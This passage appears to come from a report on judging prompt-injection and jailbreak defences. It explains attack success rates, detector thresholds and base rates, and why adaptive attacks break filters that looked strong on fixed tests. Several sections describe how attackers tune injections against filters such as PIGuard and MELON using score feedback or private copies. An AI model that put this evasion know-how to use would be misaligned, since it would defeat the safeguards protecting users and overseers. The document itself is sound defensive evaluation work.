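Two further tests of Opus 5 without safeguards show that a per-attempt success rate is a poor guide to the outcome of a campaign. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each scenario. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on coding tasks and 0.54% on tasks in a graphical interface, but it broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 graphical ones. All of the roughly 15 successes on the graphical interface occurred in that one scenario. Fourteen scenarios are too few to show that graphical interfaces are safer in general, but in these sets, an attacker with 200 tries was much more likely to break a coding scenario than a graphical one.

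These tests also leave out difficulties that attackers face in a real campaign. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target's setup, and that each further attempt raises the chance of detection. Fifty strange emails to the same company may attract attention, but they probably won't if each goes to a different company. An injection on a public web page can reach every assistant that reads the page without the attacker sending anything more.

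### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public Gray Swan competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. They breached every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In nearly all scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user, so the share of attempts that led to a harmful action was higher.

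For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even late in the competition, so more attempts would presumably have produced more successes. Those successes might not have covered every scenario, however. After about 12,000 attempts, participants had broken Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The organisers later reran some of the successful attacks. On the Claude and GPT models, an attack that had worked once worked again on the same model at least half the time. An average success rate of 0.5% therefore combines a great many attempts that had almost no chance with a few attacks that work about half the time. The vendor's four successful emails may well work about that often too.

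The competition also shows how duplicates can make a result look too precise. For assistants that use software tools, Dziemian and colleagues give a success rate of 4.82% with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. That is about the interval one would get by treating some 90,000 attempts as independent. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, and people reused attacks that worked. The organisers removed exact copies but not rewordings. One participant succeeded 63 times with almost identical text, across 21 scenarios and 9 models. A realistic interval would be wider, but calculating it would require knowing how the attempts group by participant and technique.

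The competition's success rates average over beginners and experts, so they are not an upper bound on what an expert could achieve under the same conditions. The researchers describe them as an upper bound on this type of vulnerability because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which does favour the attacker. However, when the organisers ran a collection of attacks that had each beaten at least one model, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, five times its average in the competition.

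### Measuring effort in computation

Counting tries treats all of them as equally expensive. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure an attacker's effort in floating-point operations instead, the elementary calculations that a computer performs when it runs a model. Their risk-compute curve has two quantities, both of which depend on λ, the number of steps the attacker may take:

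risk(λ) = share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps

compute(λ) = average number of operations spent per request, up to the first success or step λ

Plotting risk against compute for each λ gives the curve. Compute includes running the target model, the judge, and any other model or calculation the attack needs. Two useful summaries are the compute at which the risk first reaches 50% and the average height of the curve, which shows how much risk the attacker achieves along the way. Two models that both fall to every attack within ten steps have the same ten-step ASR, but the curves show whether one took six times as much compute to break.

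The researchers tested ten open models with three jailbreak methods. The table gives results for the most resource-intensive method, which requires access to the model's weights, and the least resource-intensive, which uses ready-made templates.

| Model | Method | Success within 10 steps | Operations to reach 50% (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Expensive | 99% | 20 |
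| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Expensive | 73% | 400 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Cheap | 99% | 8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Cheap | 94% | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | Expensive | 36% | Never reached |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | Expensive | 67% | 189 |
| Qwen3-4B | Cheap | 86% | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | Cheap | 83% | 25 |

A larger model took twenty times as much effort to attack with the higher-effort method but less than three times as much with templates, so an attacker would use templates. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B slightly harder to attack with templates but considerably easier to attack with the higher-effort method. Its effect was also uneven, as reaching 50% success with templates took about five times as much effort in the hardest category of harm as in the easiest. In the Tulu 3 family, the model was most resistant after the first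 stage of training, which used example answers. Two later stages weakened it, raising the ten-step success rate of templates from 50% to 67% and then to 90%.

When the researchers used the compute-intensive method to develop attacks on a small open model and then tried them on a larger one, the attacks succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly with computation and then levelled off, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped much. A single attack success rate would not show this plateau.

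The intervals for these results have the same problem as the competition's. Ehghaghi and colleagues give most ten-step rates to within one or two percentage points, based on ten runs over the same 200 requests. Those intervals measure how much the rate varies between repeated runs. A fresh set of 200 requests could by itself shift a rate near 50% by up to about 7 points.

The differences in computation are also small in practice. The runs with the compute-intensive method took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or between one and three minutes each, which would deter hardly any attackers. The tests covered small models, at most ten steps and no attacks adapted to a particular defence, so the computation needed to attack large commercial systems could be quite different. For the email filter, the number of messages sent before somebody notices, or the hours of skilled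 work, would probably be a better measure than computation. The same kind of curve works with either.

### Attacks of a kind that nobody sampled

Every interval so far describes what would happen if someone drew more attacks from the same pool. The design effect corrects for a pool with fewer distinct techniques than it seems to have, but not for techniques missing from the pool. *AutoPI* points out that a benchmark's ASR averages over the techniques in the benchmark, so it does not reflect weaknesses to techniques the benchmark omits. *AutoPI* recommends reporting coverage beside the success rate, and measures it as the share of its technique categories in which at least one injection succeeded. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, proposes measuring coverage by six broad classes of attack rather than by the number of prompts, but it infers this from its classification and has not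 tested whether it improves evaluations.

The Good-Turing method estimates how much of a population a sample has missed by dividing the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the sample by the sample size. If 8 of the vendor's 400 emails each used a technique found in no other email, about 2% of further emails from the same source would use a technique not yet seen. But with 20 techniques in 20 wordings each, no technique appears only once, so the estimate is zero. That would be correct for further emails from the vendor's source, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who invents a new technique.

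## Reading a detection rate

Besides the attack success rate, the vendor reports that the filter flagged 380 of the 400 attack emails, a detection rate of 95%. A filter that withheld every email would score 100%, so the figure means little unless the buyer knows what share of harmless emails the filter withholds at the same setting. The vendor hasn't supplied that share.

### Thresholds and operating points

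Most detectors give each message a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. The threshold determines both the true-positive rate, which is another name for the detection rate, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless messages that the detector flags. Together, these two rates are the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages.

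Developers commonly set a detector's threshold by first choosing a false-positive rate they can tolerate. For a rate of 1%, they score a sample of harmless messages and place the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. They then measure the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that score above the threshold. Because the threshold depends only on the harmless messages, an unrepresentative sample of them can make both rates misleading.

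In *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of such detectors, the commercial product Lakera Guard flagged 95.3% of jailbreak attempts, almost exactly the email vendor's figure. It also flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. It would presumably flag ordinary prompts far less often, but the 95.3% detection rate does not measure false alarms of either kind.

### What AUROC leaves out

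Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless message, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody could use. Suppose 5% of harmless messages score higher than every attack, and the other 95% score lower than every attack. The AUROC is 0.95, which looks excellent. But a threshold that allows 1% false positives is higher than every attack's score, so the detector catches none of them. If the company could tolerate slightly more than 5% false positives, the detector would catch every attack.

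Real detectors can come close to this. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on 47,611 examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, instructed to judge each input, had the highest AUROC, 0.897, and caught 8.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Jev, a decision model, had a lower AUROC, 0.871, but caught 12.5%. Two small classifiers from Meta caught about 1% each. These figures come from an artificial mixture of four benchmarks in which 88% of the examples were attacks, so they don't predict how well the detectors would do on a company's mail.

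### When attacks are rare

Suppose the company receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 10 are malicious, and the filter has a 1% false-positive rate. On average it flags 9.5 of the 10 attacks and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless messages. That makes about 1,010 alerts a day, fewer than 1% of them real. In general,

share of alerts that are real = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where π is the share of messages that are attacks (here 0.0001), TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The result is the detector's precision.

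A test with many attacks hides this. If the vendor had added 400 harmless emails to its 400 attacks, the same filter would have raised about 384 alerts, 380 of them real, for a precision of 99%. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) checked eleven published evaluations of detectors of hijacked assistants. In test sets that also included harmless cases, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

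The argument comes from older work on intrusion detection, which uses software to search logs for break-ins. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit such a system.

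The email filter behaves the same way. Perfect detection at a 1% false-positive rate would still leave 99% of alerts false. Raising the threshold helps much more, but costs detection. The rates in the first two columns below are invented, apart from the vendor's 95%:

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Attacks missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
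| 99% | 10% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 95% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 100 | 6.5% | 3 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 10 | 29% | 6 |

A company might have people check the flagged messages and release the harmless ones. If each message took a minute, this would take about 17 hours a day at the vendor's setting. Reviewers would see around 105 false alarms for every real attack. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with this, but research in power stations and factories suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm that is wrong half the time. If reviewers mistakenly release one real attack in five, the effective detection rate falls from 95% to 76%.

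Sending only the uncertain cases to a reviewer may not save much work. Lan and colleagues sent the cases a detector was least certain about to GPT-5.5 for a final decision. To miss no more than 1% of attacks, they had to send GPT-5.5 more than 91.8% of all inputs, and the combined system still blocked more than 40% of the harmless ones. These results are partly due to how strict they had made GPT-5.5, which rejected 98.6% of harmless inputs in an earlier calibration run.

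Much lower false-positive rates are possible in some settings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic system that looks for jailbreaks aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Its first stage can flag conversations readily because a flag there only sends the conversation to a stronger classifier. If the email filter had a false-positive rate of 0.05% and still caught 95% of attacks, about 16% of its alerts would be real, but the vendor's test provides no evidence that it could do this.

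### Which harmless messages set the threshold

Precision also depends on what the harmless messages look like. One detector trained by Abbasi and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were real. That rose to 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary, and fell to 3.9% when all of them were chosen to be hard to tell from attacks. For an email filter, the hard cases might include the IT department's own warnings about phishing. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), detectors gave near-certain attack scores to harmless texts that used security vocabulary but contained no injected instruction.

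A detector with a low false-positive rate on ordinary prose can still have a high one on the text an AI agent reads. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen injection detectors on the records and confirmations that software tools return to an agent. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs on one agent benchmark and 66.9% on another. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, the 30.1% rate would have interrupted 69.1% of tasks. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, an assistant that reads five emails for one task has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, if the alarms are independent.

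*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest evidence on how thresholds carry over. It studies four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals, such as its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a prompt), and includes a simple text-based detector for comparison. It uses the detectors to protect four openly available chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) against attacks from twelve published families of jailbreak.

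The researchers set each threshold to allow 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied the same thresholds to harmless prompts that real users had typed. A detector called MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these, depending on the model it protected. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could explain a rate of up to about 9%. On a second collection of real prompts, the false positive rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. MTK produced fewer false positives when calibrated on an equally small sample of real prompts than on Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered, not just the number.

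Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates back to around 5%, but also lowered detection. With the Dolly threshold, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) had caught an average of 76.5% of attacks on Vicuna, but only by flagging 16.4% of harmless prompts. With the new threshold, it caught 40.3% of attacks.

The email buyer can avoid this problem fairly easily by running the filter on a day's mail without withholding any of it. Attacks are so rare that nearly every flag on ordinary mail is false, so the share of emails flagged is a good estimate of the filter's false-positive rate. The sample needs to be large, because by the rule of three, no flags in 400 harmless emails is still compatible with a rate of 0.75%, or 750 false alarms a day. No flags in 30,000 would lower that limit to 0.01%.

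### Changes after launch

Vendors adjust their safeguards when customers complain or new threats appear, which changes the operating point. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85% in the company's testing. By contrast, a new classifier described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* documentation warned developers that the company was still calibrating its classifiers and might reroute legitimate security work to another model.

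If the email vendor responds to complaints about false alarms by raising the threshold, the 95% detection rate no longer describes the product. Fewer false alarms don't prove that protection has weakened, since better training can reduce them without lowering the detection rate. To find out, someone has to measure both rates again on the new version.

### Detection by attack family

An average detection rate depends on which attacks the tester included, and in what proportions:

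average detection = sum over families of (family's share of the test × detection rate for that family)

Tehabsim and colleagues reset the thresholds using real users' prompts, then measured MTK's detection rate for each of the twelve families. The averages below weight every family equally. False positive rates were between 3.2% and 5.4%.

| Protected model | Average AUROC | Average detection | Best-detected family | Worst-detected family |
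|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 57% | 96% | 3% |
| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 74% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 61% | 100% | 11% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55% | 92% | 3% |

The worst family on Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.918, yet MTK caught only one of its 500 prompts. For the same family on Llama 2, detection jumped from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. This resembles the invented example in which all the attacks scored just below a small group of harmless messages.

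The prompts in that family all shared one underlying request, so the researchers built 850 more with different requests. MTK still missed almost all of them on Llama 3 and Vicuna, and 89% on Llama 2. When the researchers sent the same requests to the two Llama models without the jailbreak, MTK caught more than 93%.

The other detectors had gaps too. At the 5% setting, 11 of the 16 pairings of internal detector and model caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one family, even though their AUROC for that family was at least 0.85. At the stricter 1% setting, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model. The text-based detector caught every prompt from MTK's worst family on Llama 3 but averaged only 23% across all twelve families, which is a reason to consider using several detectors together.

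None of these failures required an attacker to adapt, because the study deliberately uses a non-adaptive threat model in which attackers submit only published jailbreaks. An attacker who tunes prompts to evade the detector could succeed more often. The exact rates may not carry over to commercial products, because the four protected models are small and old by current standards and some detectors were adaptations of the original code.

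Detection rates for injection detectors also depend on the choice of attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Liu traced the difference to PIGuard's training data, which contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs. PIGuard's developers had kept BIPIA's test attacks out of the training data, but the test and training attacks came from the same generator. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in a second agent benchmark, though only as short prompts. When the instructions were hidden inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, Horizon-Labs, had trained on inputs formatted like tool outputs. Liu audited its main training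 sources and found none of the benchmarks' attacks.

Suppose again that the vendor's emails use 20 techniques, with 20 wordings of each, and that the 20 emails the filter missed all use one technique. The filter then catches 19 of the techniques every time and always misses the other one. It scores 95% only because the missed technique makes up 5% of the test emails. If half of the emails had used that technique, the filter would have scored 50%.

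An attacker can send only emails that use the twentieth technique. Four of those 20 emails succeeded against the assistant, so this attacker's success rate is about 20% per email rather than 1%. An attacker who doesn't know which technique to use can find out by trying a few. The detection rate of the weakest family is therefore much more informative than the average about the risk from such attackers.

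Small samples can make a filter's lowest detection rate look worse than it is. If the true rate were 95% for each of 20 techniques, a test with 20 emails per technique would still show a rate of 85% or less for at least one of them about four times in five. Chance can't plausibly explain a filter catching 0 of 20 emails, but a buyer who sees 16 of 20 should ask for tests on more emails of that kind before drawing conclusions.

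The list of families also goes out of date. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail from the security company Sangfor. The company dealt with 15 new threat scenarios in two months.

### Changing the reference data

Some detectors compare each prompt with a stored set of examples, so their detection rates depend on which examples the developer chose. MTK, one such detector, uses 1,600 examples, half harmless and half malicious. Tehabsim and colleagues redrew this reference set while keeping the test prompts the same. On Mistral, the detection rate for one family of malicious prompts ranged from 0% to 100% across the draws, although the average AUROC changed relatively little.

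They then replaced 200 of the malicious examples with new ones resembling that family and reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious examples.

| Protected model | Target family, control | Target family, matching examples | Other 11 families, control | Other 11 families, matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0% | 71% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
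| Mistral | 36% | 32% | 42% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

The new examples closed the gap on Llama 3 and Vicuna but reduced detection of the other attack families. On Mistral, they reduced detection of every family. A vendor that announces a fix for a new attack should therefore also retest against the old ones.

The choice of reference set can also make a published result look too good. Of 50 random configurations of MTK, the one its developers released had the highest average AUROC on three of the models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why. They recommend reporting results over several reference sets, which would give a buyer a better idea of how a newly configured copy will perform.

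### Flagging an attack and preventing harm

Some missed attacks do no harm, such as the 16 emails that got past the vendor's filter but still failed. Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 responses that an automated judge had marked as successful jailbreaks and found only 3 that gave harmful help someone could act on. So they treat their detection rates as the share of attack prompts flagged and make no claim about how much harm the detectors prevented.

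The two measures can even rank controls differently. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on simulated household robots. It recorded how often an unsafe instruction got past the guardrail and how often the harm then happened in the simulation. With no guardrail, harm happened in 48% of attempts.

| Guardrail | Attacks not flagged | Harm done |
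|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard, checking the robot's plan | 82% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, checking the instruction and camera image | 54% | 29% |

RoboGuard missed far more attacks but allowed slightly less harm. Harm fell by 24 percentage points although RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attempts, so some of the fall must have another cause, such as variation between runs. Still, a buyer who compared only the detection rates would have picked the guardrail that allowed more harm.

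A detection rate also doesn't show whether detections come early enough to prevent harm. The email filter scans messages before the assistant reads them, so it can prevent the theft of a file. A detector that read the assistant's logs the next morning could have the same 95% detection rate, but it would detect thefts only after they had happened. The detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested also work after the fact. They examine the record of a session once it has ended, so they can identify a hijacked assistant but can't stop it.

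## How results change when attackers adapt

An adaptive attacker proposes an attack, observes how the system responds, keeps whatever came closest to working, changes it and tries again. Nasr and colleagues find that most adaptive attacks on language models follow this loop, whether a person, a search program or a specially trained model proposes the attacks.

The loop can succeed quickly where a fixed test finds nothing. Suppose an email gets past the vendor's filter and hijacks the assistant only if it has three properties, and a random change supplies each of them one time in 20. Only one random email in 8,000 has all three, so a test on 400 random emails would find no successful attack about 95% of the time. But an attacker who can tell when an email has gained one of the properties needs about 20 tries for each, or 60 in total. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked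 needs about 8,000 tries against the same filter, because they can't tell whether a failed email had any of the properties.

### What makes the gap large or small

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker, but attacks can succeed without that knowledge. MELON, a defence against prompt injections, runs the assistant a second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the assistant takes the same actions again. Nasr and colleagues used an automated search to find attacks against MELON on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it.

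How much an attacker gains by adapting also depends on the feedback they get. They may see a model's internal calculations, its outputs with numerical scores, or only its outputs. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search received the filter's score and verdict on every attempt. They argue that with only a yes or no on whether the attack worked, the search would have been guesswork. In the email example, an outsider who hears nothing back can't tell whether the filter withheld the message or the assistant read it and ignored it. A rejection notice would reveal which happened, and an automatic reply might. A filter that blocks silently should therefore have a smaller gap than one that gives reasons for its decisions, although none of the studies discussed here measured the difference.

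Withholding feedback doesn't help if the attacker has a copy of the filter. Anyone who can buy or download the filter can practise in private, see every score, and send the company only the finished attack. The copy may differ from the company's installation in its settings or in the assistant behind it, so some attacks will fail when used against the company. But the new attacks in CAISI's test also worked in unfamiliar environments, so an imperfect copy may be good enough to practise on.

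An attacker without a copy has to make failed attempts where the defender can see and limit them. In the invented example, an attacker who needs 60 tries on average has about a 1% chance of finishing within ten. Real searches are not much faster. Across the models and defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the median number of tries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, counting only the searches that succeeded. A strict limit of ten tries would have stopped more than half of those searches for every model and defence. Such a limit is harder to enforce for email than for a service that requires an account, because new sender addresses are free. The UK AI Security Institute developed an automated attack that got past classifiers AI companies had deployed, but the search raised a great many flags, which gives a provider the chance to notice and ban the account.

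Some attackers can choose their goal. CAISI measured success rates for five injection tasks separately and found that some were well above the 57% average and others well below it. Getting the assistant to download and run a malicious program worked often and would do serious damage. Stealing a large amount of the user's data worked much less often. An attacker who will accept any kind of damage can pick the task on which the system is weakest, but one who wants a particular confidential file cannot.

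A buyer of the email filter can find out most of this without running an attack, by asking the vendor whether outsiders can buy the product, what a sender sees when the filter withholds a message, and whether anything counts repeated attempts across different senders.

### The same mistake with image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers learned about the gap between non-adaptive and adaptive test results by breaking one another's defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and broke seven, six of them completely. Developers then began to run their own adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences whose developers had tried to do this. The developers' attacks had been too weak. A developer's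 claim to have tested against adaptive attacks therefore needs checking, just as an attack success rate does.

According to Nasr and colleagues, one method of hardening image classifiers has given meaningful protection even when attackers adapt, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. The method generates new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training, rather than reusing old ones.

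An automated adaptive attack is a weaker test of a language-model control than of an image classifier. Attack algorithms for image classifiers were fast, reliable and more effective than any human, so a defence that survived a well-run one had passed a serious test. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often succeed where these attacks fail.

### Twelve published defences

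Nasr and colleagues first released their study in October 2025, and it also appears in the 2026 programme of the USENIX Security conference. They selected twelve defences of four types and, for each defence, chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They chose from four kinds of attacker: an algorithm that uses the model's internals, a language model trained by trial and reward, an automated search guided by a language model, and people. They checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes find inputs that are scored as successes without achieving the goal.

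Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, and adaptive attacks succeeded against them at least 95% of the time. Three others train the model on known attacks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against those at least 96% of the time. The rate for MetaSecAlign, one of these three, was 96%, whereas its developers had reported 2% on a fixed set of attacks. Attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The last two defences, MELON and Data Sentinel, rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Attacks on Data Sentinel made the model perform the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The original reports for most of the twelve defences gave near-zero attack success rates.

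The next table adds the same attacker's results with no defence, which these headline figures leave out. The results are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the AgentDojo benchmark. The automated search had up to 800 tries per scenario (a user's task paired with an attacker's goal), while the fixed attack used one stock template.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, adaptive search | Median tries to first success | Harmless tasks completed |
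|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added instructions) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

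PIGuard cut the ASR from 30% to zero on the fixed attack, a relative reduction of 100%, but only from 100% to 71% against the adaptive search, a relative reduction of 29%. A buyer who relied on the first result would have expected far more protection than the filter gave against the adaptive search. PIGuard was still useful there. It lowered the adaptive ASR by a similar amount on the other three models tested, between 26 and 39 percentage points, and more than tripled the median number of tries on Gemini.

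PIGuard also reduced the share of harmless tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep even their modest advantage if someone tuned them to a tolerable false-positive rate.

The fixed attack did carry some information about which defences were better. The two with a fixed ASR of zero also had the lowest adaptive ASRs, and the undefended model did worst on both measures. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, though, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, so it could not distinguish between them. The adaptive ASRs there ranged from 47% to 81%, and the undefended model's was 75%. A fixed result of zero can mean that the defence is good, that the model was already resistant to that attack, or that the attack was poor. (With only about 80 scenarios per model, a difference of a few points between two defences means little.)

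### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants did not know which defences they might be facing, but they could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, which real attackers usually can't do. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest and the automated search covered, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

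This comparison partly reflects the number of participants, because it sets a single run of the search against everyone who entered. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The collective result is more relevant to a public chatbot, which faces everyone at once. A company worried about one determined outsider would learn more from the individual results, though that outsider may be better than the best of these three.

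The contest also showed that the share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of a control when attackers choose how often to try and what to learn from, because it depends on the attackers as well as the control. Nasr and colleagues gave this share with and without the defence for 30 pairings of a defence with a model. In 17 of the 30, it was higher with the defence on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the filter PromptGuard was present. MELON was an exception, with a lower share in five of its six pairings. A filter is unlikely to make an assistant that much easier to hijack, so the participants in the two versions probably differed in skill or persistence, or had learned something in one that they used in the other.

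### Studies with smaller gaps

In CAISI's test, new attacks raised the ASR on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%, which fits the pattern of very large gaps. CAISI reports that this version of the model was much more robust than its predecessor against attacks that testers had used before, so progress measured on old attacks may not carry over to new ones.

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller difference. They tested seven existing defences, most of them also in the study by Nasr and colleagues, on two small open models. For each defence, they compared the most successful of several fixed attacks with the most successful of six adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was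 11.5 percentage points.

These gaps are hard to interpret because the fixed and adaptive attacks were run on different tasks. He et al. ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40. As in *PIPETTE*, they chose those 40 because stock attacks already worked on them, which should exaggerate the gap.

But the adaptive attacks were weak. An attacker who tried each stock attack in turn would have succeeded on all 40 cases against undefended Qwen3-4B. The six adaptive attacks succeeded on an average of 32.1% of cases, and the one modelled on the search by Nasr and colleagues reached 57.5%. In at least one of the six, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, whereas Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. A capable attacker would presumably try the stock attacks first and adapt only where they failed, so the worst-case success rate must be higher than the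 adaptive figures.

The two studies also differ on which defences hold up. PIGuard was the most resistant filter in the earlier tests by Nasr and colleagues, but in the later study, on Qwen3-4B, it gave no protection against adaptive attacks. The average ASR was 33.8% with PIGuard and 32.1% without it. MetaSecAlign, which had failed 96% of the time in the earlier study, cut the average to 12.5%. The models, attackers and tasks all differed, so neither result is necessarily wrong, but a buyer can't assume that the gap reported for a named product will apply to another system.

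He et al. also tested their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check each action against the user's request. Its average ASR on Qwen3-4B was 2.9% under both fixed and adaptive attacks. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded in 3 of the 40 cases, which gives an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 20%. The low rates are encouraging, particularly because the same attacks succeeded more often on average against every other defence. However, if an attack rarely succeeds against the undefended model, its failure against RETA is only weak evidence that the defence works.

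### A guard that faced its attacker again

*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular kinds of work. A malicious skill can lead the assistant to leak or damage files while carrying out an innocent request. The paper's guard, SkillSonar, is itself a skill, with instructions for the assistant to check risky actions against the user's task.

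To build their test set, Yang and colleagues had one AI system write malicious skills, watched another system use them, and fed the reasons for each failure back to the first. They kept 206 skills that had succeeded. This process adapted the attacks to an assistant without the SkillSonar guard, so the test of SkillSonar itself used a fixed set of attacks. A vendor that advertises a test on "adaptively generated attacks" may have done no more than this.

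| | ASR without SkillSonar | ASR with SkillSonar | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, kinds of risk used in developing the guard | 48.2% | 10.4% | 78% |
| Fixed attacks, other kinds of risk | 60.6% | 11.5% | 81% |
| Attacks refined for three rounds against the finished guard | 45.1% | 22.9% | 49% |

When the attacker adapted to the finished guard, the ASR roughly doubled, and the guard's relative reduction in ASR fell from about 80% to 49%. This result is one of the more useful ones for a buyer because it includes a baseline for the adaptive attack. However, the attacker had only three rounds to adapt, and the ASR might have continued to rise with more. The attacker also had help that outsiders usually lack, because in the procedure that produced the original attacks, the judge read the full record of each attempt and suggested changes.

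### Low rates on recent models

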